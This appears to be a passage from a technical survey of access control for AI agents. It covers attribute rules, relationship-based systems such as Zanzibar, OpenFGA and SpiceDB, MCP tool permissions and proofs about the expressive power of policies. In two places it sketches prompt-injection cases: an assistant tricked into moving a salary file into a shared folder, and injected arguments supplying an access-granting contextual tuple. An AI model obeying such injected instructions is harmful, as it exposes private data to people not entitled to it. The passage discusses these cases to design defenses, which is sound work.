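A rule makes it easy to check whether Bob may read a particular document, but it is much harder to list every document he may read, or everyone who may read the salary file. Auditors and search tools both need these reverse queries. Hu and colleagues warn that finding everyone with access to an object may require simulating a request for every known user. Listing Bob's documents this way would take one check per document. At 5 microseconds each, a million checks would take 5 seconds, plus the time to retrieve a million sets of attributes.

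Biswas and colleagues point to a more general difficulty for administrators who want to know which combinations of attribute values a rule would allow, whether or not any current user has them. This problem is NP-complete for rules in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", so no known method solves every case quickly. If the rules use first-order logic, which can also refer to "every" or "some" object, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always give a correct answer.

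An alternative to writing the policy as a formula is to store it as a list of permitted pairs, each containing one user label and one object label. Finding what a user can access then only requires looking up the pairs with that user's labels. However, the list can become exponentially longer than the equivalent formula. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have about a million possible combinations, and in the worst case the list has to include a large share of them.

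Cedar restricts what rules can express so that a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, can analyze them. The solver can determine whether two sets of rules ever give different results and produce an example if they do. An administrator can use this to check whether an edit to the refund rule allows any requests that were previously denied. This comparison took about 75 milliseconds on average across the three sample applications. The analysis covers all possible data, so it doesn't list the documents that Bob can read today.

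A system can sometimes turn a simple rule into a database search. When Bob requests a $180 refund at 10:30, he meets every condition except the one about the account's region, which depends on the account. The accounts he can refund are those with region = "EU", which a database can find quickly. The folder rule doesn't simplify this way, because the database would still have to follow the links between teams, folders and documents, or someone would have to store the results in advance.

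## Relationship-based access control: permissions as paths in a graph

Alice can read the launch plan because she belongs to the project team, the team can view the project X folder, and the plan is in that folder. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) stores these three facts separately and derives the permission from them. The facts form a graph in which people, groups, folders and documents are nodes and relationships are edges. Alice has access if the right kind of path connects her to the plan.

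### From social networks to Zanzibar

The approach grew out of social networks, where members wanted to share photos with friends, or friends of friends, and no administrator could assign roles for them. In the 2000s, Barbara Carminati and colleagues proposed rules that tested the type, depth and trust level of a relationship. Sandhu's lecture slides, *Relationship-Based Access Control (ReBAC)*, date the model to 2008 and show how researchers wrote such rules. For example, the pattern (f*, 3) matches anyone within three friendship links. In 2011, Philip Fong defined a more general model, with a policy language based on modal logic, and applied it to health records.

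In *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, Crampton and Sellwood (2018) extend the idea to computer systems of any kind. They point out that to read a patient's record, a user should be one of that patient's doctors, not just any doctor. Similarly, a PhD student may read other students' coursework for the course she teaches but not for the one she takes. Parameterized roles can express these rules, but may require almost as many roles as there are users.

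Their policies use path conditions, which resemble regular expressions over the labels on edges. A semicolon joins two steps, and a plus sign means one or more repetitions. A condition that covers Alice might be

member-of ; viewer-of ; contains⁺

A path from Alice to the document matches if she belongs to a group that can view a folder containing the document, either directly or in nested subfolders. A matching path gives the request a label that works like a role, and a second policy lists the actions each label allows.

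*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. The system held more than 2 trillion relationships. The paper cites none of the ReBAC research above, although it acknowledges that earlier work on access control and social graphs had explored many of the same concepts. Zanzibar is internal to Google, but OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source systems that follow its design.

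### Tuples and schemas

Zanzibar stores each fact as a relationship tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. With OpenFGA's type labels added, the company's tuples might include these:

```
group:x-team#member@user:alice
folder:project-x#viewer@group:x-team#member
folder:designs#parent@folder:project-x
document:design#parent@folder:designs
folder:payroll#owner@user:bob
document:salaries#parent@folder:payroll
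```

The first tuple makes Alice a member of the project team. The part after `@` in the second tuple is a userset, the set of all subjects that have a given relation to a given object. This userset contains every member of `x-team`, so a single tuple shares the folder with the whole team. The `parent` tuples connect objects to each other and don't grant access on their own.

A schema defines which relations each type of object can have and how some relations follow from others. This one, in OpenFGA's language, is enough for the tuples above:

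```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type group
  relations
    define member: [user, group#member]

type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner: [user]
    define viewer: [user, group#member] or owner or viewer from parent

type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner: [user]
    define viewer: [user, group#member] or owner or viewer from parent
```

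The square brackets list the kinds of subject that a stored tuple may name. OpenFGA rejects tuples that name any other kind, so nobody can make a document a member of a group by mistake. The rest of the `viewer` line makes every owner a viewer, along with every viewer of the parent folder.

SpiceDB, developed by the company AuthZed, separates stored relations from the permissions that follow from them. Its equivalent of the last line is

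`permission view = viewer + owner + parent->view`

Here `viewer` covers only the stored grants, `+` means "or", and the arrow follows the link to the parent folder.

### What the operations mean

Each definition in a schema is a formula for a set of users. Let U(o, r) be the userset of relation r on object o. A check is a query about one subject, one relation and one object, and its result is

check(u, r, o) = true if and only if u ∈ U(o, r).

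Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define authorization this way in a framework for AI agents that builds on OpenFGA. Six operations are enough to build the sets. The table uses the syntax from OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*, applied to a document d:

| Operation | Example | Who is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | `[user, group#member]` | Users in stored tuples for this relation, and the members of any userset in those tuples |
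| Computed | `owner` | Everyone with the `owner` relation to d |
| Follow a relation | `viewer from parent` | Every viewer of any object that is a parent of d |
| Union | `editor or owner` | Everyone in at least one of the two sets |
| Intersection | `editor and authorized_user` | Everyone in both sets |
| Exclusion | `editor but not blocked` | Everyone in the first set who is not in the second |

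If D(d, viewer) is the direct set, the schema's last line means

U(d, viewer) = D(d, viewer) ∪ U(d, owner) ∪ ⋃ U(f, viewer),

where the final union runs over every folder f that is a parent of d. The definition is recursive because a folder's viewers include those of its own parent.

Intersection can limit how far sharing spreads. In an example from OpenFGA, a folder's viewers must also be members of the organization that owns it, so an outsider gets no access even if someone shares the folder with them.

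Exclusion needs more care because a missing tuple can grant access, whereas with the other five operations it can only deny access. For example, if a rule includes `but not blocked` and the security team blocks a user, but the write of the `blocked` tuple fails, the user keeps access.

Exclusion can also cause contradictions when groups contain other groups. Suppose the schema defines a group's members as the people added to it, except those it blocks, and someone then blocks the group's own members. Alice, whom an administrator added, would be a member only if she were not a member. Nix explains in *OpenFGA's Move to Weighted Graph Resolution* that future versions of OpenFGA will reject schemas that allow such loops. Schema designers can avoid the loop by defining ordinary nested membership first and applying the exclusion in a separate relation.

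### Tracing a check

Suppose Alice's assistant calls `read_document` on the project's design document, which is two folders down. The enforcement point sends the check (`user:alice`, `viewer`, `document:design`), and the engine works through the tuples:

1. No stored tuple gives anyone the `viewer` or `owner` relation to `document:design`, so neither of the first two parts of the definition helps.
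2. The document's parent is `folder:designs`. Alice can view the document if she can view that folder.
3. That folder has no viewers or owners of its own either, but its parent is `folder:project-x`.
4. The viewers of `folder:project-x` include the userset `group:x-team#member`. Alice can view the folder if she belongs to that group.
5. The tuple `group:x-team#member@user:alice` exists, so the check returns true.

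Applying the same procedure to the salary file leads to the payroll folder, whose only tuple for these relations names Bob as owner. The folder has no parent, so no paths remain and the check returns false. As with roles, the company doesn't need a rule forbidding Alice to read salaries.

The steps are given in order only to make them easier to explain. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar converts a check into an expression of "and", "or" and "not", evaluates its parts at the same time, and cancels the remaining parts once one settles the result.

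This recursion handles the chains of folders that were awkward for attribute rules. An administrator doesn't need a condition for each depth, and moving the project X folder changes one `parent` tuple rather than a value on each of its 200 documents. This is why Pang and colleagues added the operation that follows a relation. The operation needs one tuple per step in the hierarchy, and a service can change its inheritance rules without rewriting the tuples.

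But the same convenience means that moving a document into a folder can also share it. If the assistant has a tool for moving files, an injected instruction could make it move Bob's salary file into the project X folder while it works for him. Everyone on the project team could then read the file, even though nobody edited a permission. A company should therefore treat permission to change a `parent` tuple as permission to share.

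### Listing what a user can reach

With attribute rules, a reverse query, such as listing every document Alice may read, can require a separate check for each document. A relationship engine can instead start at Alice and follow edges to her groups, their folders and the documents inside. The work then depends mainly on how much of the graph she can reach, so records she can't reach need not slow the query.

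Zanzibar's Expand call returns a tree of the users and groups that have a given relation to an object, including relations that follow from the schema. The Zanzibar paper describes no call that lists every object one user can access. OpenFGA has added one, ListObjects, along with ListUsers, which returns a flat list of the users who have a given relation to an object.

These lists can be incomplete. According to OpenFGA's *Relationship Queries*, both calls stop by default after 3 seconds or 1,000 results and return what they have found. An agent's menu of tools may therefore lack a tool the agent is permitted to use. The problem is more serious for an auditor listing who can read the salary file, because someone with access may not appear. An administrator can raise both limits, and an auditor should have this done before relying on the result.

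Reverse queries also tend to be slower than checks. AuthZed's *Querying Data* lists SpiceDB's queries roughly in order of expected performance and how often developers should use them, starting with the single check.

### Adding circumstances

A plain Zanzibar tuple contains an object, a relation and a user, so it has no field for the time, the network address or the size of a refund. If Bob shares the payroll folder until Friday, a person or a program has to delete the tuple on Friday. Social network researchers had found the same limit. Sandhu notes that relationship models lacked attributes such as a person's age or the length of a friendship, and describes an extension in which a photo rule requires every friendship on the path to be at least three months old.

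Later systems account for the circumstances of a request in two ways. The first is the contextual tuple, a relationship that the application sends with a single query and the engine doesn't store. OpenFGA suggests it for people who belong to several organizations but should see only the content of the one they are logged into. The application sends a tuple for the current organization, and the schema requires both that tuple and a stored membership for access.

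The engine treats a contextual tuple as true. In an example from OpenFGA's documentation, Bob has stored access to one document, and a contextual tuple that makes him a reader of a second adds that document to the list of those he can read. For an agent, therefore, only the enforcement point should write contextual tuples, using sources such as the access token. If it built them from the model's arguments, an injected instruction could supply the missing edge between Alice and the salary file.

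The second is the condition, a test that someone attaches to a stored tuple and the engine evaluates during the check. OpenFGA added conditions after its first release, and SpiceDB has an equivalent feature that AuthZed's *Caveats* describes. Both use Google's Common Expression Language for the test. Bob's grant could use this one:

```
condition until(expiry: timestamp, now: timestamp) {
  now < expiry
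}
```

The tuple that makes Alice a viewer of the payroll folder would store Friday evening as `expiry`, and the enforcement point would send the current time as `now` with each check. After Friday evening, the tuple still exists but no longer grants her access.

A condition only determines whether one edge is present for a particular check and, as Ibrahim and Li point out, doesn't add a new operation on sets. It therefore limits a single route, and any other route still grants access. If Alice also belongs to a group that can view payroll, she keeps her access after Friday. A limit that must apply to everyone, such as a ban on access from outside the office, has to go into the schema as an intersection, or onto every tuple that could grant access.

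Conditions can also make it harder to find out who has access. When OpenFGA first released them, its Expand call didn't take them into account, so the tree it returned could include people whose grants had expired.

### A model for MCP servers

OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers* applies these features to tool calls. The schema has four types: users, groups, roles and tools. A stored tuple can make one user, or every member of a group, an `assignee` of a role. A tuple can also grant the `can_call` relation on a tool to one user, to everyone who holds a role, or to `user:*`, which makes the tool public. A grant to one user or to a role can carry a condition, `temporal_grant`, which compares the current time with a starting time plus a duration.

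A role is an ordinary object here, and the people who hold it form the userset `role:admin#assignee`. In the published example, Anne is a manager, and three tuples allow her to call the tool `greet`:

```
group:managers#member@user:anne
role:admin#assignee@group:managers#member
tool:greet#can_call@role:admin#assignee
```

These tuples reproduce the two central relations of role-based access control. The `assignee` tuples record who holds each role, and the `can_call` tuples record what each role permits. Pang and colleagues report that several Google services have built role-based policies on Zanzibar in a similar way. A role hierarchy would need one schema change, to make the assignees of a senior role also assignees of a junior one.

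However, the model has no sessions. In role-based access control, Alice can start her assistant with only `x-viewer` active, but here every role she holds counts in every check. To let her activate only some of her roles, a developer could require a contextual tuple for each active role as well as the stored assignment.

The server prepares the list of tools with a reverse query, ListObjects. Carl belongs to no group, so the query returns only the public tool `get_datetime` for him. Anne gets all four tools. Hiding a tool makes a mistaken call less likely, but the server still has to check each call, because a hidden tool's name, such as `greet`, could reach the model through a document or an earlier session.

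In OpenFGA, a single tuple can grant temporary access. For example, with a tuple that lets Carl use the `greet` tool for an hour from 10:00, a check at 10:30 returns true and one at 11:30 returns false.

The example also has a `get_documents` tool whose results depend on the caller. Anne and Beth, who works in marketing, can both call it, but a second relation on the tool, `can_view_private_documents`, includes only administrators, so Beth gets only the public documents. This relation covers all private documents at once, so it couldn't separate Alice's folder from Bob's. The company's `read_document` would need to check both `can_call` on the tool and `viewer` on the particular document. OpenFGA recommends defining separate types for resources when many tools have permissions of this kind.

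The model doesn't represent the agent. Permission checks use only the user's identity, so Alice's shared assistant and her experimental agent get the same results. However, a schema can also define agents and tasks as subjects.

### Deep graphs, wide graphs and missing tuples

The work a check requires depends on the shape of the graph. Pang and colleagues found that following references one at a time works well for most groups but becomes slow when groups are deeply nested or have many subgroups. Width can matter more than depth. A chain of 20 nested groups takes about 20 lookups, while a group with 20 subgroups that each have 20 more is only two levels deep but has 420 subgroups to search in the worst case. For this reason, Nix criticizes OpenFGA's older check algorithm, whose only guard against complexity was a fixed depth limit of 25. When a developer saves the schema, the replacement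 algorithm estimates how much work each route will take. It then tries the routes that need less work first.

Google's solution for its most complicated groups is an index called Leopard, which works out the nesting in advance. It stores the groups that each user belongs to directly and all the groups nested inside each group at any depth. Alice belongs to group G if

(groups Alice is directly in) ∩ (G and all groups nested inside it) ≠ ∅.

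The index replaces the search with a single intersection, but it has to be kept up to date. Changing one tuple can require tens of thousands of changes to the index.

A relationship engine also normally needs an application to have written the relationships before a check, whereas an attribute-based engine needs its facts at the moment of decision. If a document moves on the company's file server but the matching tuple doesn't change, the check follows the old path. If each of a million documents is in a folder, the engine needs at least a million `parent` tuples.

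Some relationships don't need to be stored as tuples. Pang and colleagues let services such as Drive and Photos infer a file's owner from the beginning of its identifier, which saves a tuple for each private file. An application can also send a user's groups as contextual tuples if the access token already lists them, but those tuples only help with checks that involve that user. An auditor listing everyone who can read the payroll folder would miss people whose access depends on group memberships recorded only in their tokens.

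### Numbers in a graph

Some attribute rules translate easily into paths. The refund rule required Bob and the customer's account to have the same region. In a graph, the region becomes a node:

```
region:eu#staff@user:bob
account:4471#region@region:eu
```

The definition `can_refund: staff from region` then allows Bob to refund the account because Bob and the account both have an edge to `region:eu`. This works because the rule tests whether two values are equal, and equal values can share a node.

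The $250 limit can't be expressed as a path unless the company creates a node for every amount, or for bands of amounts, and another component picks the right one. The practical solution is to attach a condition to the tuple that lets the finance department call `issue_refund`. The tuple can store the limit of 250, and the enforcement point can send the refund amount with each check.

This adds a small attribute rule to one edge, with some awkward effects. If Bob also holds a manager's role with a limit of $5,000, he has two routes to the tool, and the higher limit applies. The condition also complicates listing the tool, because the server has to prepare the list before the model has chosen an amount, so the engine can't yet evaluate the limit. A developer could define two relations, one without the condition for listing the tool and one with it for calling the tool.

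OpenFGA also limits how much computation a condition can use and how much data a tuple can store for it, to protect the server from malicious expressions. Comparing two numbers should fit easily within those limits, but a long refund policy belongs in a policy language. A limit on refunds in the past hour is even harder to express as a condition, because the count changes with every call. Another component would have to keep the count and send the current value with each check.

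## What has been proved about the relative power of the three models

Each of the three models can reproduce some of what the others do. A role can be represented as a user attribute or as a node in a relationship graph, and an attribute such as region can also be a node. Researchers have compared the models' expressive power, meaning the range of policies each can represent, to find out whether some policies are possible in one model but not in another. Their published answers have often conflicted, partly because they disagreed about what it takes for one model to represent another's policies.

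### Simulating one system with another

Researchers usually compare access control models by simulation, in which a system of one kind reproduces the behavior of another. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) gives a simple example. An access control list records who may use each resource. To simulate it with roles, an administrator gives each user a private role. "Grant Alice access to the launch plan" then becomes "add access to the launch plan to Alice's role", and an ordinary role check determines whether she can read it.

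A simulation also has to keep up when permissions change. Tripunitara and Li (2007), in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, therefore describe an access control scheme by four things:

- a set of states, each holding all the permission data at one moment
- a set of queries, such as "Can Alice read the salary file?"
- a relation, written ⊢, that gives the answer to each query in each state
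- a set of rules for changing one state into another

Write s ⊢ q if the answer to query q in state s is yes. A mapping σ translates the states, rules and queries of scheme A into those of scheme B. State s in A matches state t in B if, for every query q in A,

s ⊢ q if and only if t ⊢ σ(q).

The mapping is a state-matching reduction if every state A can reach has a matching state that B can reach, and vice versa. A plain reduction requires less, because B may use a different state to match each query.

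The difference matters for questions that combine several facts. Suppose Bob hands ownership of the payroll folder to Carol. In scheme A, one command transfers ownership, so the folder always has exactly one owner. In scheme B, an administrator adds Carol and removes Bob in separate steps. In both schemes, Carol can become the owner and Bob can stop being the owner, but only in B can they own the folder at the same time. A plain reduction does not always preserve this distinction. Tripunitara and Li prove that a state-matching reduction preserves the answer to every question about what could ever happen or will always be true, even if the question combines queries with "and", "or" and "not".

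They then applied this test to RBAC. RBAC specifies how to store permissions but not how to change them, so they paired it with ARBAC97, a published set of administrative rules. They compared the combination with a simple scheme in which a resource's owner can grant rights to others and transfer ownership. The owner-controlled scheme has a reduction to RBAC, but not a state-matching one. Earlier papers had called RBAC more expressive than such schemes.

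Those papers had used a looser standard, which required only that an implementation of one scheme could do the other's job. Tripunitara and Li show that under this standard, RBAC has no more power than one of the most basic schemes, in which only the owner of a resource can grant access to it and ownership never changes. Another paper had already used RBAC to simulate a far more powerful scheme. Almost every model would therefore count as equally powerful, which makes the standard useless for comparing them.

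Limiting the number of steps a simulation may take would not fully fix this, because the limit would ignore the time it takes to check permissions. Giving Alice the `x-viewer` role lets her read 200 documents in one step, while a table with a cell for each user and resource would need 200 changes, so roles would count as more powerful. But checking the table takes a single look-up, while a simple role system has to collect Alice's roles and then search their permissions. Tripunitara and Li conclude that there is a trade-off between the time to update permissions and the time to check them.

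Garrison and Lee separate these requirements into independent properties. Two systems might have to agree only on access decisions, or also on other queries, such as whether Alice holds a particular role. A simulation might have a limit on extra storage or on the number of commands, or it might have to avoid intermediate states such as Bob and Carol both owning the folder. When Garrison and Lee classified earlier kinds of simulation this way, they found that many were strict in different respects, so results that relied on different kinds could not always be ranked by strength. Tripunitara and Li's test, for example, is neither stricter nor looser than three of the others.

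One of the properties concerns who carries out each command. Suppose Alice can share her own document in the old system, but the equivalent command in the new one requires an administrator. The new system can still reach the same permissions, but Alice's assistant now needs help from a component with administrative authority to share documents for her.

### Encoding roles as attributes

ABAC can represent the basic role check directly. Let roles(u) be the set of roles active for user u, stored as an attribute of the user. Let permitted(op, o) be the set of roles that may perform operation op on object o, stored as an attribute of the object. The rule is

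allow(u, op, o) if and only if roles(u) ∩ permitted(op, o) ≠ ∅.

For the launch plan, permitted(read, launch-plan) = {`x-viewer`}. Alice's roles include `x-viewer`, so the rule allows her to read the plan. An administrator can represent a role hierarchy by adding `x-editor` to the set.

The reverse encoding only partly works. If every attribute has a short, fixed list of values, an administrator can create a role for each combination, as in the company's 600 roles. But someone must reassign the roles whenever a value changes, and roles can't represent the size of a refund.

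The extra power of attributes can also make a system harder to analyze. In *Expressive Power, Safety and Cloud Implementation of Attribute and Relationship Based Access Control Models*, Ahmed (2017) studied ABACα, an attribute-based model that other researchers designed to be just powerful enough for common forms of role-based, owner-controlled and label-based access control. Its attributes take values from fixed, finite lists. Ahmed proved that an algorithm can always determine whether a user could ever gain a particular permission in this model. One extension of ABACα, however, can simulate a Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer that question for every policy in the extended model.

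### When attributes can represent relationships

*Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* (Ahmed, Sandhu and Park, 2017) shows that whether ABAC includes ReBAC depends on what kinds of value an attribute can have. Some researchers had argued that ABAC does include ReBAC, because an attribute can record a relationship. Others replied that ReBAC added something new with chains such as "friend of a friend".

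They call an attribute an entity attribute if its value is another entity in the system. The launch plan's `parent` attribute is one, because its value is the project X folder, which has attributes of its own. Bob's `department` is a non-entity attribute if its value is the word "finance". A rule can follow a chain through entity attributes, as in `owner(parent(d))`, but the chain ends when it reaches a non-entity value.

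An attribute can also be structured, meaning that its value has several named parts. These are the main results:

| Attributes in the ABAC model | Graph in the ReBAC model | Which is more expressive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entity only | Plain nodes and edges | Incomparable |
| Entity only | Plain nodes and edges | Equal |
| Entity and non-entity | Nodes also have properties | Equal |
| Entity only | Edges also have properties | ReBAC |
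| Structured entity | Edges also have properties | ABAC |
| Structured, both kinds | Nodes and edges have structured properties | Equal |

The equality in the second row follows from a direct translation. Each entity becomes a node, and each entity attribute becomes a type of edge. For example, the launch plan's `parent` attribute becomes an edge from the plan to its folder. The same translation works in reverse.

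Properties on edges are harder to translate. Suppose Bob shares the payroll folder with Alice until Friday and with Carol indefinitely. The Friday limit belongs to Alice's access to this folder, so it can't be a property of Alice or of the folder alone. A plain list of viewers has nowhere to put it:

`viewers(payroll) = {alice, carol}`

A structured attribute can keep each viewer and limit together:

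`grants(payroll) = {(alice, Friday), (carol, no limit)}`

OpenFGA stores the same information as a condition on a relationship tuple. Structured attributes are more powerful than ordinary edge properties because one structured value can contain another. The two models are equally powerful again if the graph's properties can also be structured.

If an attribute's possible values are fixed in advance, it can't refer to a folder that someone creates tomorrow, but a graph can add a node for it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore require entity attributes whose range can grow if ABAC is to match a changing graph. This requirement is easy to meet in practice, but it does apply to systems whose agents create documents.

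These are conceptual comparisons with proof sketches. Ahmed and colleagues avoided Tripunitara and Li's framework, which requires a complete specification of each model and produces results only for the models specified. Their approach covers whole families of models but leaves some gaps. For example, the sketch for the first row explains why non-entity attributes can't represent relationships, but not why a graph couldn't represent those attributes. A graph often can, as when the company made the EU region a node. That makes the region an entity, so the result depends on what the designer decides to count as an entity.

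The comparison also doesn't cover policy languages. The company's folder rule needs an operator that follows chains of any length, and a language may lack one even if its model can store the same relationships. Some relationship-based languages also lack one, including the language in *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (Bui, Stoller and Li, 2017).

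### Following a chain or storing its result

Ahmed and colleagues compare the two ways of handling chains in an attribute-based system. They use the name attribute chaining for following the links during each check, as in this test for the launch plan:

alice ∈ members(viewer_team(parent(launch-plan)))

A composite attribute is a result the system has stored in advance, such as each document's list of readers. Bui and colleagues note that designers of attribute-based systems typically work around the lack of chains by duplicating information in this way, for example by giving each user a `college` attribute.

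| | Attribute chaining | Composite attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a check | Polynomial in the size of the graph | Constant |
| Work for a change | Constant | Polynomial in the size of the graph |

A composite attribute also has to record how Alice got access. Suppose she belongs to both the project team and a launch team, and both teams can view the folder. If each document lists only "alice" as a reader, removing her from the launch team could delete her name even though she still has access through the project team. Ahmed and colleagues solve this by storing each path separately, in a similar example about friends of friends. Here the list would contain "x-team.alice" and "launch-team.alice", and removing her from the launch team would delete only the second.

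A system can also combine the methods. If f stands for one link and ff for a stored attribute covering two, then a chain of four links is

f(f(f(f(u)))) = ff(ff(u)).

The check takes two look-ups rather than four, and each stored value depends on a shorter part of the graph. Zanzibar's Leopard index for nested groups is a similar compromise.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend composite attributes for graphs that rarely change, and chaining for dense graphs that change often. They expect a mixture to work best for most systems, but they didn't build or time any of these designs. Stored results suit an agent that makes dozens of calls between permission changes, provided that the system applies every change correctly.

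### How rules combine

Two systems that can test the same facts may still be unable to express the same policies. For example, one might have rules that deny access, while the other has only rules that permit it. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) analyzes these differences. It calls each test a condition and assumes only that the condition is true or false for a given request. A condition might test an attribute, such as whether a document is highly sensitive, or a path, such as whether the user owns the folder that contains it. The results therefore apply to both ABAC and ReBAC.

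Suppose the company wants its staff to be able to read any document they have permission to view, but an agent acting for them to need a person's approval for each call. The policy uses three conditions:

- u: the user can view the document
- g: the caller is an agent
- a: a person has approved this call

Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false. Masoumzadeh and colleagues call each combination a minterm. It describes one complete situation, and a policy amounts to the set of situations in which it permits access:

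| True conditions | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| u | Alice opens the document herself | permit |
| u, a | Alice opens it herself, and someone has also approved | permit |
| u, g | Her agent requests it without approval | deny |
| u, g, a | Her agent requests it with approval | permit |
| any combination without u | The user can't view the document | deny |

One situation is above another if it has all the same true conditions and at least one more. Here, {u, g} is above {u}, and {u, g, a} is above both. This order gives sets of situations four possible shapes:

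- **Upward-closed:** if the policy permits a situation, it also permits every situation above it.
- **Downward-closed:** if it permits a situation, it also permits every situation below it.
- **Convex:** no denied situation lies between two permitted ones.
- **Co-convex:** no permitted situation lies between two denied ones.

Masoumzadeh and colleagues then examine six ways to combine rules. Every rule joins its tests with "and". A test is positive if it requires a condition to be true and negated if it requires the condition to be false.

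| Tests | Rules | If no rule applies | If rules conflict | Sets it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negated | Permit | Deny | No conflicts | Any |
| Positive | Permit and deny | Deny | First applicable rule wins | Any |
| Positive | Permit and deny | Deny | Deny wins | Convex |
| Positive | Permit and deny | Permit | Permit wins | Co-convex |
| Positive | Permit and deny | Deny | Permit wins | Upward-closed |
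| Positive | Permit and deny | Permit | Deny wins | Downward-closed |

Each design can express exactly the sets of the shape listed for it. In the last two rows, one kind of rule has no effect. For example, if the default is to deny and permit always wins, a deny rule never changes the outcome.

Basic role-based access control produces upward-closed sets, because activating another role can add permissions but never remove them. A relationship schema with no exclusions and no tuple conditions also produces them, because an extra tuple can only add access.

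### An agent policy that deny rules can't express

The company's policy isn't convex, because it denies {u, g}, which lies between two situations it permits, {u} and {u, g, a}. The third design in the table (positive tests, a default of deny and deny rules that always win) therefore can't express it.

To permit {u}, the company needs a permit rule that tests only u or has no tests. That rule also applies to {u, g}, where the agent has no approval, so a deny rule has to cancel it there. The deny rule can test only u and g, alone or together, because no other conditions are true in {u, g}. Both are also true in {u, g, a}, so the rule denies the approved call too.

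Switching to a default of permit, with permit rules that always win, doesn't help, because the policy is not co-convex either. {u} is permitted but lies between two denied situations, {u, g} and the one in which nothing is true.

Two rules are enough if negated tests are available:

1. Permit if u is true and g is false.
2. Permit if u and a are both true.

OpenFGA can write the first of these with `but not`, and Cedar also allows negated tests. With only positive tests, the company can use an ordered list in which the first applicable rule wins:

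1. Permit if u and a are true.
2. Deny if g is true.
3. Permit if u is true.

If an administrator swaps the first two rules, the system denies every agent call, approved or not. If the administrator swaps the last two, agents can read documents without approval. The second mistake is more dangerous because it produces no error message.

These results also help explain why negated tests are strictly more expressive than deny rules, which Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran (2022) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations in Access Control Models*. They used Tripunitara and Li's framework and considered only systems in which either permit or deny always takes precedence. The 2026 paper adds ordered rules, which have the same power as negated tests. It also shows that deny rules add no power to a system that already has negated tests, although they may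 make some policies easier to read.

### Changing the conditions changes the result

The limit on deny rules applies to a particular set of conditions. Suppose the enforcement point can also test h: a person is making this request directly. The company can now replace g with h and write the policy with positive tests alone:

1. Permit if u and h are true.
2. Permit if u and a are true.

This policy is upward-closed in u, h and a, so it doesn't need deny rules, negated tests or a particular rule order. The company could instead add the condition "an agent is calling without approval", then permit u and deny that condition, with deny always overriding permit. In both cases, another component determines whether the new condition holds before the rules run.

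The choice of conditions also affects what happens when information is missing. If a request arrives without the agent's identity and the system treats g as false, the rule "permit if u is true and g is false" lets the agent read the document without approval. A rule that requires h to be true denies the call when the system can't establish h and treats it as false. Testing for a person is therefore safer than testing for the absence of an agent, as long as an agent can't make h true by using the person's login session. The proofs don't cover missing information, because they assume that every condition is either true or false. Masoumzadeh and colleagues leave unknown values to future work.

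### Converting a policy to another system

A company that replaces its policy engine needs to know whether the new one can express its existing policy. The new engine may be able to do so even if it is less powerful in general. For example, if a policy written with negated tests is convex, positive tests and deny rules can replace the negated tests.

Determining whether such a conversion is possible is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every policy. Three situations are enough to prove that a conversion is impossible, which makes that result easy to verify. For the company's policy, the three situations are {u}, {u, g} and {u, g, a}. Proving that a conversion is possible requires ruling out every such triple, and with 30 conditions there are about a billion situations.

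Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that testing for convertibility is hard by relating it to the problem of determining whether a logical formula F is true for all values of its variables, which is already known to be hard. They add two new conditions, c₁ and c₂, and construct a policy that permits access in three cases: when c₁ and c₂ are both true, when both are false, and when F is true. If F is always true, the policy permits everything and is convex. If some values make F false, then with those values fixed, the policy permits access when neither new condition is true, denies it when only c₁ is true, and permits it when both are, so it is not convex. The policy is therefore convex exactly when F is always true, and a fast test for convertibility would also quickly determine whether F is always true.

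Converting policies between the four less powerful designs is much easier, and testing whether a conversion is possible takes polynomial time. Suppose a company's policy denies by default, uses only positive tests and has deny rules that override permit rules. The company wants to know whether permit rules alone would be enough. When every condition is true, every deny rule applies, so a policy with any deny rules denies that situation. A policy with only permit rules and positive tests must permit that situation if it permits anything. The conversion is therefore possible only if the original policy has no deny rules, or if its deny rules cancel every permit rule so that it permits nothing.

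The harder conversions may still be manageable in practice. Masoumzadeh and colleagues report that their earlier method for converting negated tests to deny rules runs in reasonable time when it uses solvers for logical formulas.

### Costs that the proofs don't count

A policy can be expressible and still be too long to use. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that negated tests can express any set of situations by writing one rule for each permitted situation. With ten conditions, this method can produce up to 1,024 rules. Real policies often have much shorter versions, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

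Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features complicate policies and raise the risk of misconfiguration, so a model with more features isn't automatically better. Ahmed and colleagues also call for comparisons of performance, maintainability and robustness.

Garrison and Lee recommend that an organization first describe the decisions it needs to make, then use expressive power to eliminate systems that can't make them. It can compare the remaining systems on cost and ease of use. The refund tool's $250 limit eliminates basic roles. All three models are usually powerful enough to decide which tools an agent can see, so the company can choose the one its administrators find easiest to maintain for that purpose.

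## An agent acting for a user: how each model represents it

A check normally names one subject, such as Alice in (`user:alice`, `viewer`, `document:design`). When her assistant requests the document for her, two principals are involved, but the check can still name only one. The developer has to decide which one to name and how the access decision will account for the other.

The Astrocyte software project identified each caller by a single string, such as `agent:support-bot-1` or `user:calvin`, according to its design record *ADR-002*. This worked while each deployment had one agent and one user, but it couldn't represent the bot acting for Calvin. Some commercial services have a similar limit. In the Cedar schema that AWS generates for AgentCore Gateway, each request has one principal, either a signed-in user or an AWS identity. Rules can also test other claims (named values) in a signed-in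 user's access token, so a developer who wants to test both the user and the agent has to put the second one in a claim.

### Four designs

Suppose agent a requests operation op on object o for user u, as part of task t. Let P(x) be the set of (operation, object) pairs that principal x may perform. Four designs differ in which set must contain (op, o):

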